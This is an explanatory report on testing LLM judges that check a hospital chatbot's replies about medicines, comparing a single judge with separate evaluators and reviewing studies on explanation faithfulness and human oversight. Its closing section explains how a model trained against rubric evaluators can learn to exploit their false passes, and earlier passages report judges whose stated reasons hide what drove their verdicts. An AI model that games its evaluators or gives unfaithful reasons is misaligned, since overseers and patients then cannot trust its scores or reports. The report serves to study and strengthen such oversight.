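The hospital now has ten checks, an evaluator for each, a simple router and a veto for check 1. Before using this system on every reply, it should test whether one call to a good model, with the same ten checks in the prompt, does as well. A single judge costs less and has fewer parts to maintain. In a broad comparison by RAND, a research organisation, a single judge was also usually more accurate.

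### A fair test

The test starts with labels from the people whose judgement counts, here the pharmacists. They might label 500 replies on every check, as in the search for overlapping evaluators. They should also decide whether they would send each reply, and do so before they see the checks, which may change what they notice. Two pharmacists should label some of the same replies, because their disagreements show how much agreement the hospital can reasonably expect from a judge. A team with no labels yet can practise on public datasets. *RubriX* (2026) lists several with expert labels for each check, including HealthBench, with 29,511 judgements by physicians, and JudgmentBench, with about 20,000 by practising lawyers.

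The hospital should then run four evaluators on the labelled replies. All four should use the same underlying model and receive the patient's question and the leaflet.

- *One verdict:* a single judge reads the whole rubric and decides whether to send the reply.
- *Ten verdicts in one call:* the judge reads the same rubric and answers every check, and the hospital's usual rule combines the answers.
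- *The modular system:* each check goes to its own evaluator.
- *Repeated verdicts:* the one-verdict judge runs as many times as the modular system calls a model, and the majority decides.

If a judge does better when it gives ten verdicts in one call than when it gives one, answering the checks separately helps. If the modular system does better still, using separate evaluators also helps. The comparison needs to include a single judge asked many times because repetition alone improves accuracy, as Lifshitz and colleagues found with their verifiers. Staff should also put similar effort into every prompt, and use only replies outside the test set to adjust the prompts.

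Small differences may be due to chance. Suppose the modular system judges 460 of the 500 replies correctly and the single judge 450. If there are 50 replies on which only one of them is right, the modular system is right on 30 of those and the single judge on 20. Fifty coin tosses would split at least this unevenly about one time in five, so the hospital couldn't conclude that either was better.

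For each check, the hospital also needs to know how often the evaluator passes replies that the pharmacists fail (the false pass rate) and how often it fails replies that they pass (the false fail rate). Accuracy alone isn't enough, because if only 2 per cent of replies lack the bleeding warning, an evaluator that passes every reply is 98 per cent accurate. Measuring the false pass rate takes many faulty replies. An evaluator that catches all 30 faulty replies in a test could still miss nearly 10 per cent of faulty replies in general.

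The hospital can measure the same two error rates on each check for a single judge that gives all ten verdicts in one call. It can then keep a specialist evaluator only for the checks where the specialist makes fewer errors than the single judge, and leave the other checks to the single judge.

### What an unmatched baseline hides

If a team compares its new system with an older, weaker judge, it may credit splitting for gains that came from elsewhere. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in its report of RAND's results. The graders scored how far language models had complied with harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. A grader's error was the average distance between its score and the experts' score, as a share of the scale.

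Four OpenAI models graded responses less accurately when the grading was split into separate criteria. Their error was 9 to 14 percentage points higher than when the same models graded each response in one call with the original rubric. The split grading still had an error 11 to 17 points lower than that of Prometheus, an open model trained for grading, but that improvement came from using better models.

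RAND's headline result, reported by Dev and colleagues, is that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 points compared with Prometheus and a small model, GPT-4.1 nano. This doesn't measure the advantage of one call over splitting the evaluation.

The single judge also needs the same information as the modular system. If the modular system is given the leaflet and the ten checks, while the single judge is given only the reply and a request for a mark out of ten, the test may mostly measure the value of the leaflet.

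### RAND's comparison

Dev and colleagues tested five ways of using a language model to score an answer:

1. *Single rubric:* one call contains the experts' full rubric, the scale and the answer.
2. *Metaprompting:* a model first rewrites the rubric, adding an expert persona, decision rules and examples. The grader then uses the new version in one call.
3. *List of items:* the grader judges in a separate call whether the answer contains each required item, and a program adds up the points.
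4. *Criteria decomposition:* a model turns the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, each with its own scale, and a program adds up the weighted scores. An optimiser chooses the weights using 85 synthetic answers.
5. *Prompt optimisation:* a program called DSPy searches for instructions and examples that reduce the grader's error on synthetic answers.

Experts had graded all four sets of test material. There were 235 school essays, 596 HarmBench responses, 48 answers to specialist biology questions (BioTAQ), and 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA through a company's software (TwistDNA). Dev and colleagues used criteria decomposition only for the essays and HarmBench, whose rubrics call for more interpretation, and the list of items only for the two biology sets. The errors were as follows, with lower figures being better:

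| Test set and method | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, single rubric | 0.134 | 0.119 | 0.128 | 0.129 | 0.136 |
| Essays, decomposition | 0.136 | 0.155 | 0.142 | 0.167 | 0.180 |
| HarmBench, single rubric | 0.098 | 0.105 | 0.114 | 0.146 | 0.133 |
| HarmBench, decomposition | 0.235 | 0.196 | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.387 |
| BioTAQ, single rubric | 0.120 | 0.131 | 0.152 | 0.175 | 0.263 |
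| BioTAQ, list of items | 0.144 | 0.146 | 0.136 | 0.148 | 0.155 |
| TwistDNA, single rubric | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.105 | 0.060 |
| TwistDNA, list of items | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.086 | 0.131 | 0.081 |

Decomposition had a higher error than the single rubric in all ten comparisons. The gap was large on HarmBench for every model. On the essays, it exceeded the margin of error for three models but not for GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini.

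Judging items one at a time helped the three smaller models on BioTAQ, where an answer could have up to 22 required items, but not GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to apply many criteria at once. With only 48 questions, most of these differences could be due to chance. On TwistDNA, using the list of items gave worse results with every model, though again within the margin of error.

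Of the five methods, the single rubric had the lowest error in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and test set, and tied for the lowest in another. Metaprompting did about as well on the essays, but its error on HarmBench was at least 0.44 with every model. Prompt optimisation was erratic. Its error on HarmBench was 0.116 with GPT-4.1 mini but 0.469 with GPT-4.1.

### Why decomposition may have done badly

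RAND's implementation may account for some of these results. The optimised essay prompt that Dev and colleagues reproduce asks for a score from 1 to 4, but the experts scored from 1 to 6. That mistake alone would have kept the grader from giving the best essays their proper score.

The decomposed essay criteria have a similar problem. The example in the appendix checks whether essays use evidence "from source texts", but the experts' rubric doesn't mention source texts, and RAND told its human graders that the essays needed none. A check like this penalises good essays for not meeting a requirement that nobody gave the students, just as the generated checks in Asgari and colleagues' experiments failed correct security reports.

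The weights are also suspect. In the same example, the optimiser gave 49 per cent of the weight to structure and coherence and only 8 per cent to language. With the same number of criteria as in the main test, GPT-4.1 mini had an error of 0.090 on the synthetic essays but 0.142 on the real ones. Dev and colleagues think the method overfitted to the synthetic answers.

On HarmBench, the rule for combining the scores may have worsened the system's results. The experts' rubric contains conditions that override everything else. For example, a harmful response should score 0 if it doesn't match the request. A weighted sum of nine subcriteria can't apply such a condition, so the response may get partial credit.

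RAND's results are therefore stronger evidence against generating checks and weights in this way than against splitting in general. The list of items tests splitting more fairly, because it used items from the experts' own rubrics and simply added up the points. It helped small models on one of the two test sets and did not help the larger models on either.

Dev and colleagues left out models that reason before they answer, because these cost more, take longer and give less repeatable results. All five models they tested are now old. Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment, a partial repeat with reasoning models from 2026, found little overall difference in accuracy between one call per check and one call for the whole list, but it didn't include a judge that gave only an overall score.

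### Legal answers and two kinds of expert grade

The strongest published result in favour of splitting comes from Thomson Reuters. Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, describe a system called DeCE, which compares a legal answer with a reference answer by an attorney. It splits the answer into claims to calculate precision, P, and the essential part of the reference into a list of criteria to calculate recall, R. The score

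F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

combines the two and gives recall more weight.

Legal experts applied the same approach to 100 answers, judging which criteria each answer met and how accurate it was. DeCE's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.35 for a single judge that gave each answer an overall grade from 0 to 4. The single judge was well matched to DeCE in most respects. Both systems ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and were given the reference, and the single judge also had a rubric, step-by-step instructions and graded examples, but it didn't have the list of criteria.

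The result reversed when the experts gave an overall grade instead. On GPT-4o's answers to the full set of 224 questions, the single judge's grades had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' grades, compared with 0.46 for DeCE's scores. Each system agreed better with experts who had graded the way it did. The two sets of answers are different, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but within each set both systems were compared with the same labels. This gives the hospital a good reason to collect both kinds of label, because the pharmacists' decision to send a reply is the better test of the final verdict, while their labels on the checks are the better test of the individual evaluators.

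DeCE's advantage also came mainly from spotting omissions. Yu and colleagues compared it with GPTScore, which used the same model to rate precision and recall without splitting the answer or the reference. Both methods' precision scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the experts' scores. For recall, the correlation was 0.80 for DeCE and 0.56 for GPTScore. This fits Zhang's finding that splitting the reference helps a judge notice what is missing. Yu and colleagues chose F2 partly because DeCE did better on recall, so the choice favours DeCE.

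The kind of grade may explain some of the disagreement with RAND, whose essay graders gave overall scores, but not all of it. The biology experts in BioTAQ counted separate items, and splitting still didn't help the larger models there. Another likely reason is that RAND's single judge was given the list of items, while the single judge in the DeCE experiment had to work out from the reference what a complete answer needed. If so, much of DeCE's benefit may come from writing the list, and a single judge given that list might do nearly as well.

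### Aspects and yes/no questions

*DnA-Eval* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested split evaluation on pairs of answers. A model scores both answers on a few aspects, such as accuracy and depth, with a separate call for each aspect. Using only the question, it also generates a weight for each aspect. A program adds up the weighted scores, and the answer with the higher total wins. In the baseline, the same model gives each answer one overall score.

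Across four models and four datasets, DnA-Eval agreed with human preferences more often than the baseline in 13 of 16 comparisons, equally often in two and less often in one. The improvement of "up to 39.6%" in the paper's abstract is a relative gain from a single comparison, in which GPT-4's agreement rose from 42.4 to 59.1 per cent. That comparison excludes pairs that people had judged a tie. With ties included, agreement rose from 46.3 to 51.3 per cent, a difference of four questions out of 80.

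The baseline used the same models as DnA-Eval, but it wasn't fully matched. On two of the datasets, DnA-Eval had model-written questions about what makes a good answer, and the baseline didn't. DnA-Eval also made six times as many calls, and it wasn't compared with the same number of repeated overall scores. When Li, Liu and colleagues gave the aspect scores back to the model and let it choose the totals, agreement usually fell. With GPT-3.5 on one set of summaries, agreement was 60 per cent with the calculated sum, 43 per cent when the model combined the scores, and 49 per cent when the evaluation wasn't split.

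The models date from 2023 and included two small ones, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. RAND saw signs that item-by-item grading helps weaker models, so the models' age and size could explain part of the disagreement. The tasks also differed, because RAND's graders had to match the experts' actual scores, while a judge choosing between two answers only needs to detect a small difference. Several scores can reveal that difference when two overall scores would tie.

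*Ask, Don't Judge* (Cho, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) introduces BinEval, which splits the evaluation further. A model turns the instructions for a task into yes/no questions, and an evaluator answers each one independently. The score for a quality such as coherence is the share of its questions answered "yes". According to NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, a summary of the paper, BinEval had an average rank correlation of 0.563 with human ratings of news summaries, the highest of the methods tested. It did best on coherence, consistency and fluency, but an older method, G-Eval, did better on relevance, probably because relevance depends on the whole summary and is harder to divide into separate questions.

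In the main comparison, BinEval ran on Claude and G-Eval on GPT-4, so the difference in models may explain part of BinEval's lead. It may not explain all of it, because BinEval also beat G-Eval when BinEval ran on gpt-oss, a weaker model. G-Eval already scores each quality separately, so the experiment tests whether several narrow questions about coherence are better than one broad question. It doesn't include a judge that gives a single overall verdict, so its results are compatible with RAND's findings.

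In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues report that yes/no checklists also increased average agreement among 12 judge models by 0.45. The choice of judge therefore matters less, though the judges may still agree on a wrong verdict.

### Statistics about the judge and about the test set

Some common measures of reliability need no human labels, which makes them tempting for a hospital whose pharmacists are busy. But they may reveal more about the test set than about the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, demonstrates this with KR-20, a measure of how consistently a list of pass/fail checks ranks a set of answers:

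KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × [1 − Σ p_k(1 − p_k) / s²].

Here K is the number of checks, p_k is the share of answers that pass check k, and s² is the variance of the total scores. If the answers are all about equally good, their totals vary little, so KR-20 is low even with a perfect judge.

Zhu assembled short science answers from prepared sentences, so the correct verdict on each of ten checks was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the wrong verdict 4.7 per cent of the time. KR-20, a measure of internal consistency, was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have looked no more reliable by this measure. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality.

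The *dependability index* and *Livingston–Lewis accuracy* can be mistaken for the probability of a correct decision. With a pass mark of five checks out of ten, Claude's decision was right for 92.8 per cent of answers. The dependability index, which compares squared distances from the pass mark, was only 0.60. Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.81, lower than the proportion of correct decisions because it treats the ten checks as a random sample from a larger pool and counts sampling variation as error. Perfect verdicts scored lower than Claude's on both statistics, at 0.54 and 0.78.

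Adapted to the hospital, Zhu's advice on what to measure is:

| Question | What to measure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the final decision match the pharmacists'? | Accuracy against their labels | The judge |
| Which checks does the judge get wrong, and in which direction? | False pass and false fail rates for each check | The judge |
| Does the wording of the instructions change the verdicts? | Variation across several wordings | The judge |
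| Do the checks rank these replies consistently? | KR-20 | The replies and the checks |
| Would a reply still pass with a different sample of checks? | Livingston–Lewis accuracy | The replies and the checks |

Testing whether a judge's scores depend on the wording of its prompt doesn't require labels. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a test that adds typos, blank lines and synonyms to the prompt to see how stable the scores are. It treats a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model isn't fit to judge. Zhu objects that the measured reliability also depends on how much the sampled answers differ in quality.

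The error rates for individual checks were more useful than any of the label-free statistics. Claude was much too lenient: it accepted 10.4 per cent of the points that an answer didn't contain and rejected only 0.1 per cent of the points it did contain. Five of the 130 checks accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a team would know to rewrite those five first.

The results should also include missing verdicts. A program couldn't read Claude's output for 30 of the 210 answers, and the accuracy of 92.8 per cent leaves those answers out. If they count as errors, accuracy falls to 79.5 per cent.

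### The cost of 10,000 replies

Suppose the hospital judges 10,000 replies, and the patient's question, the reply, the leaflet and the general instructions come to 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that providers charge for. Each check adds 60 tokens. The judge writes 300 tokens to explain an overall verdict, or 100 for each check. If the provider charges $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, and the model writes 100 tokens per second, the costs are:

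| | One verdict | Ten verdicts, one call | Ten separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Input tokens | 26 million | 26 million | 206 million |
| Output tokens | 3 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Cost | $41 | $76 | $256 |
| Writing time per reply | 3 seconds | 10 seconds | 1 second in parallel, 10 in sequence |

The first figure is realistic for a small or older model. Dev and colleagues graded 47 essays with GPT-4.1 for $0.19, or about $40 per 10,000 essays.

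Most of the extra cost of separate calls comes from sending the leaflet ten times. Some providers discount repeated input. If the hospital paid a tenth of the normal price for the repeated text, ten calls would cost about $94. The cost therefore usually rises much less than the number of calls. With GPT-4, DnA-Eval made six times as many calls as its baseline and cost 3.5 times as much. Returning all ten verdicts from a single call, as in *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (2026), keeps a record of every check and costs little more than one long answer.

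The hospital's own design would need about nine calls per reply, because check 10 uses a program, checks 4 and 5 share a call, and the fact checker needs at least two.

Parallel calls save time on average, but the system has to wait for the slowest one. If 5 per cent of calls take longer than five seconds, and the delays are independent, 40 per cent of replies will wait that long for at least one of their ten verdicts. Similarly, if 1 per cent of calls return output the program can't read, nearly 10 per cent of replies will lack at least one verdict until the system retries.

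Staff time is likely to cost far more than computing. If a pharmacist needs five minutes to label a reply on all ten checks, labelling 500 replies takes about 42 hours and costs $2,500 at $60 an hour. Deciding only whether to send each reply might take two minutes per reply and cost $1,000 for all 500.

Every evaluator also needs upkeep when the provider updates the model. Someone has to rerun the labelled replies, look at the new errors and perhaps change the prompt. If this takes three hours per evaluator, each update costs $180 for a single judge and $1,440 for the eight model-based evaluators in the hospital's design. The larger figure is more than five times the cost of judging 10,000 replies with ten separate calls.

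## What the breakdown explains

A modular evaluator costs more and needs more upkeep, but it leaves a record of every verdict for the hospital's staff to consult. If the rule for combining verdicts is simple, the record fully explains how they produced a decision. It explains why an evaluator gave a particular verdict only if the evaluator's stated reason is the real one. It can't show whether the hospital chose checks that capture what matters to patients, because it contains nothing to compare them with.

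### Tracing a disputed decision

Suppose the chatbot tells the patient on warfarin, "Avoid ibuprofen unless your pharmacist agrees, because the two together make it harder for your blood to clot." The reply also suggests paracetamol and lists the signs of serious bleeding. The system blocks it, and a nurse objects that nothing is wrong with it. A pharmacist can trace the decision in three steps:

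1. *The total.* The final score is 0. The reply scored 0.9 on the weighted sum, above the pass mark of 0.8, but the veto multiplied this by 0.
2. *The check.* The reply passed nine checks and failed check 1, the warning about bleeding. The log names the model and the version of the prompt that gave this verdict.
3. *The evidence.* The evaluator quoted the sentence about clotting and gave as its reason that the sentence describes an effect on clotting but doesn't warn of bleeding.

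The pharmacist decides that the sentence is a sufficient warning, especially next to a list of the signs of bleeding, and overturns the verdict. The score becomes 1, and the reply goes out.

The first step is fully explained, because the verdicts affect the decision only through the formula. The same is true of an additive model, but a neural network makes it much harder to see how the verdicts interacted. Explaining the third step depends on the evaluator citing its evidence. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking* (Vladika, Domres et al., 2025) applies this idea to medical answers by checking each claim separately against guidelines, so that a doctor can trace a verdict to its source.

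### Repairing, contesting and reweighting

The pharmacist can now add the disputed sentence to the prompt for check 1 as an example of a pass. Because check 1 runs in its own call, this can't change the other nine verdicts. The hospital only has to rerun check 1 on its labelled replies to make sure the looser prompt doesn't also accept a remark about bruising.

Quirke and colleagues make a similar argument for specialist models that answer queries. A specialist handles a narrower range of inputs, so it needs fewer tests, and repairing it doesn't affect other domains. Evaluators have this advantage only if they are kept separate, because if one call returns all ten verdicts, rewording one check could change the other verdicts.

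Staff will probably overturn many of the fails they review. Koc and colleagues had people judge a sample of individual checks from their agent benchmark without seeing the model's verdicts. They agreed with 186 of the model's 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. On safety checks, they agreed with 81 of 84 passes and 10 of 17 fails.

Real faults are rare, which makes this worse. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 replies lack the bleeding warning, and the evaluator catches 90 per cent of these but wrongly fails 3 per cent of the other 980. It then fails 18 faulty replies and about 29 good ones, so most of its fails are wrong even though it is fairly accurate. Staff who keep overturning its verdicts may stop reading them carefully. Nobody is likely to contest the two faulty replies that passed, so the hospital also needs to review a random sample of passes.

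Knowing why a reply failed doesn't always show how to fix it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) notes that an explanation of a denied request can state the rules correctly and still not help the person who was refused. If a reply fails check 10 because it is too long, a developer might shorten it by cutting the signs of bleeding, which would make it fail check 4. The developer should therefore rerun every check on the corrected reply.

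The record also shows the value judgments behind the weights. With equal weights, a calm tone counts as much as telling the patient to get urgent help, and a doctor or a patients' group can object to that. But the stated weights can mislead if the evaluators use their scales differently. Learned weights need even closer inspection because they may reflect the data more than anyone's values, as with the low weight on harmlessness in a learned aggregator.

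### Whether the stated reason is the real one

The evaluator's reason in the disputed case sounds sensible, but language models are very good at writing convincing explanations, so that doesn't show the reason caused the verdict. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) distinguishes between a *plausible* explanation, which convinces the reader, and a *faithful* one, which reflects what drove the decision.

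*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested faithfulness by attaching made-up labels to pairs of answers, for example dating one answer to 1950 and the other to 2025. Six judges chose the better answer in each pair and gave a short reason, then did so again with the labels swapped. The test used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts.

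On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose an answer 30 percentage points more often when it was labelled 2025, but never mentioned the date in its reasons. On the creative texts, the shift was 16 points for GPT-4o and 71 points for Claude 3 Haiku, and neither mentioned the date. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned the date in about half of their reasons on factual questions. On creative texts, they mentioned it in at most 5 per cent of their reasons, though the date still shifted their choices by about 30 points.

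A date can matter for a factual answer, since the information may be outdated, but it is hard to see why it should matter for a story. The judges are now old, and they may have left out some influences because they had room for only a brief reason. Still, an auditor who relied on those reasons would have missed the bias in several judges.

Asking a judge to reason through a list of criteria may not help. In a test by Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, five small open models compared two paraphrases of the same summary, one of which the researchers had padded with redundant text. They tried three procedures:

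| Procedure | Verdicts that shifted towards the padded summary | Explanations that fitted the padding |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict with a brief explanation | 4–11% | 30–55% |
| Reasoning through four criteria, then a verdict | 9–14% | 48–70% |
| Quoting evidence for each criterion, then scoring from those notes alone | 0–2% | 15–26% |

The criteria may have given the judges more ways to justify a preference for length, such as praising the padded summary as more complete. Quoting the evidence first seems to have prevented most of this. But Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and because each judge considered all four criteria together, the experiment doesn't show what separate evaluators would do.

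The hospital can still require its evaluators to quote the relevant passage before giving a verdict. A pharmacist can compare the passage with the check and decide whether the verdict is right, even if the evaluator's reason is a rationalisation. This works less well for omissions, because an evaluator that reports a missing warning has nothing to quote and the pharmacist has to read the whole reply. And a verdict that is right for the wrong reason gives little assurance that the evaluator will judge the next reply correctly.

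### Testing a check by editing the reply

The pharmacist can test the reason given in the disputed case by changing "make it harder for your blood to clot" to "make you more likely to bleed" and running check 1 several times. If the reply now passes, the wording mattered, and if it still fails, something else was at least partly responsible.

The same method can test whether a check measures what its name says. If x is the original reply and x′ the edited one, two quantities matter:

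- *Invariance* is P[J(x) = J(x′)] for edits that shouldn't change the verdict.
- *Sensitivity* is P[J(x) ≠ J(x′)] for edits that should.

The test needs both edits that should change the verdict and edits that should not, because an evaluator that passes everything has perfect invariance but no sensitivity, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has the reverse. Most research on judges' biases has measured only invariance.

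Chen and colleagues measured both in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, for judges that had to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. The experiment had four steps:

1. A language model made one small edit to a sentence. Some edits made the claim broader, for example by changing "some" to "all". Others made it firmer, for example by deleting "may". A third set changed only the formatting, the formality or the order of the clauses.
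2. A model from a different family checked that the facts were the same and that only the intended property had changed.
3. Three people compared the two sentences without knowing which was the original, and decided whether either claimed more than the evidence allowed. They confirmed 246 of the 288 edits that should matter and 96 of the 190 that shouldn't, and only the confirmed edits counted.
4. Seven judges, from other families again, graded the sentences. The researchers turned each judge's grades into verdicts, using a cut-off that kept its invariance at 90 per cent or more.

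On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5 per cent of the irrelevant edits, but changed it after only 31.9 per cent of the edits that should have mattered. Sensitivity to these edits ranged from 9.3 per cent for Llama 4 Scout to 56.1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. All seven judges noticed edits that broadened a claim more often than edits that made it firmer (38.3 compared with 26.2 per cent on average). When an edit deleted a hedge such as "may", the judges changed their verdict only 21.0 per cent of the time.

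These were mostly small, inexpensive models, and a stronger judge might do much better. Some judges may also have detected a change without lowering the grade enough to cross the cut-off. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same sentence the same grade only 41 per cent of the time, so some of its changed verdicts may have been noise. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about check 8. If the chatbot leaves out "usually" from the leaflet's statement that paracetamol is "usually" safe with warfarin, the evaluator may well pass the reply.

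People have to confirm the edits, because models miss some of the same changes as the judges. In a separate comparison, the model that checked the edits detected 24.1 per cent of the cases where a claim had become broader and only 8.8 per cent of those where it had become firmer. If it had decided which edits counted, the test would have kept mainly the changes that models can detect. Supposedly harmless edits need confirmation too, because the model that lengthened sentences at first often added phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim of their own.

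For the hospital, the test should cover all ten checks at once. Staff could start with replies that pass every check and make edits such as these:

| Edit | Verdict that should change |
|---|---|
| Replace the bleeding warning with a neutral sentence of the same length from the leaflet | Check 1 |
| Replace "paracetamol" with "a different painkiller" | Check 3 |
| Make the opening sound alarming without changing the advice | Check 9 |
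| Turn the sentences into bullet points | None |

If the alarming opening also makes the reply fail check 1, the evaluator's verdict on the warning partly depends on tone, perhaps because of a halo effect. Whether an edit is harmless depends on the check, since more formal wording shouldn't affect check 1 but might reasonably affect the verdict on tone. Staff should also rerun the checks on some unedited replies to see how often verdicts change by chance. The judges in Chen and colleagues' experiment answered only one question, so the results don't show how often an edit to one property changes the verdict on another.

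### Whether the checks capture what matters

An evaluator can pass all these tests even if patients don't need its check, and the list can still be missing a check they need. The hospital's list, for example, has no check on whether a reply says what to do after taking ibuprofen. If a patient who took two tablets this morning gets only the usual advice, the reply is inadequate, but every verdict in the record can still be correct.

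To find such gaps, the hospital needs evidence from outside the system, such as complaints or the pharmacists' decisions on whole replies. The most useful cases are replies that pass every check but a pharmacist wouldn't send. If the checks' verdicts are right, either a check is missing or the parts of the reply don't fit together.

### Whether people catch more errors

Few controlled studies have tested whether reviewers catch more mistakes when they see a verdict on each part of an answer. None of the studies described here compares one overall score with verdicts from separate specialist evaluators.

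The closest study is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an experiment at Google DeepMind in which crowd workers judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant had split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and given verdicts on the claims and the whole sentence. Ten groups of about 72 people saw different parts of this output or none of it. The main analysis covered the 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was lowest. The assistant was right about only 60.5 per cent of them.

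Reviewers who saw the evidence, the reasoning and the verdict on each claim were 86 per cent accurate when the assistant was right, compared with 71.3 per cent for those who had no help. But they did significantly worse than people without help when the assistant was wrong, so they had no measurable gain overall. Reviewers who saw only the overall verdict did not do significantly worse when the assistant was wrong, though the result was close to the threshold for significance.

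Overall accuracy improved significantly only when reviewers saw search results with quoted evidence and no reasoning or verdicts. With this evidence, their accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent when the assistant was right, and was about the same as without help when it was wrong (64.0 compared with 61.5 per cent). In a later round, when the reviewers had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate than having no help. Jain and colleagues chose sentences that were difficult for the assistant, so itemised verdicts may do less harm on ordinary ones.

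Splitting a task can also help people in some subjects and not in others. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini break difficult questions into subtasks and propose an answer to each. People then answered the subtasks where the model had low confidence, and the model combined the results. Accuracy was higher than when people worked unaided, by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual searches, although each figure rests on about 30 questions or fewer. It didn't rise on three sets of tasks about detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the subtasks covered what a conversation was about rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive. A hospital that splits its replies by medical topic could similarly miss a misleading overall impression.

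Studies suggest that doctors find itemised evidence very persuasive. Adams, Marx and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 356 clinicians rated their trust in AI treatment recommendations. Linking each claim in a recommendation to a guideline raised the share who expressed trust from 26.9 to 66.5 per cent. The trial measured trust, which is desirable only when it is warranted.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) shows that evidence can mislead as well as help. With AI assistance, the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. When the AI cited a source that supported its answer, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77 per cent of the time, up from 34 per cent without such a source. But physicians who had been right resisted wrong advice 35 per cent of the time, down from 92 per cent. The physicians themselves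 judged whether a source supported the answer, so being persuaded may have influenced their judgement.

Rubrics can be useful for other purposes. In *iRULER* (2026), rubric-based feedback helped people improve their writing and made them more confident. That study didn't test whether they noticed when the feedback was wrong.

### The record as a form of oversight

The main benefit for an auditor is being able to test the parts of a modular evaluator separately. Without access to a model's internals, the auditor can rerun one evaluator on labelled replies, edit a reply to see which verdicts change, or compare two versions of a prompt. These tests can establish how reliable a check is even when the evaluator's written reasons don't accurately describe how it reached its verdict. If the pass rate suddenly rises, the auditor can use the log to find out whether the replies, an evaluator or the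 combining rule changed.

Busy staff who see only the finished report have a harder task. If one model gave most of the verdicts, ten passes may share the same mistakes, even though they look like ten separate pieces of evidence. The report may also not mention that a check was skipped. Readers may see less reason to open the reply itself when the report looks detailed and orderly.

The hospital can reduce this risk by showing the verdicts to a reviewing pharmacist only after they have read the patient's question, the reply and the relevant passages from the leaflet, and decided whether to send the reply. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that clinicians who saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own view were more likely to defer to it. It also reports that experienced doctors coped better with the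 AI's mistakes because they could compare an explanation with what they already knew. A new member of staff may need to look up the leaflet instead of relying on the evaluator's account of it.

Each verdict should also come with the evaluator's measured error rate. A pharmacist who sees only "Bleeding warning: pass" may move on without reading the reply. Adding "in tests, this evaluator passed 10 of every 100 replies that lacked the warning" gives the pharmacist a reason to read it.

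## When a model is trained against the checks

So far, the hospital has used its evaluators to judge replies from a finished chatbot. It could also use their scores as the reward for training the next version. That would be a much harder test of the evaluators, because training tends to expose their mistakes. In the medical experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a small model wrote about a million answers during training, with each group of 16 answering the same question.

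Suppose an evaluator wrongly passes a kind of reply that the chatbot writes only once in 10,000 replies. A test on 500 labelled replies would probably miss the mistake. In training on a million replies, that kind of reply would turn up about a hundred times even if it stayed rare. Each time it scored above its group's average, the chatbot would become more likely to write it again, even with no intention to cheat.

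### More evaluators, more targets

Advocates say many narrow checks are harder to game than one score, because a trick that fools one evaluator might not fool the others. If a trick had a 10 per cent chance of fooling each of ten evaluators, and their mistakes were independent, it would have a one in ten billion chance of fooling all ten.

But a model rarely has to fool all ten evaluators. If the reward is the sum of their scores, fooling any one raises it, and the chance that the trick fools at least one is 65 per cent. Even if a reply must pass every check, the model only has to fool the evaluators whose checks it can't pass honestly. For example, a reply that meets every check except the bleeding warning needs only one false pass.

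A model can earn the whole reward by fooling a single judge, while fooling one of ten equally weighted evaluators earns it a tenth. But a check on tone applies to every reply, so a trick that fools it increases the reward whatever the patient asks. Evaluators also tend to share errors, which weakens the argument that relies on their independence.

The ProRubric experiment is the closest to a direct test. A model trained with a reward that added up separate verdicts did worse than one trained with a single overall score based on the same checklist. This is evidence against summing verdicts, but a single judge model evaluated all the checks, so the experiment doesn't show how specialists with different information would do.

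### How many new passes are false

A reward based on a list of checks can go wrong because the judge passes answers that fail the checks, or because the list leaves out something that matters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures these two problems separately.

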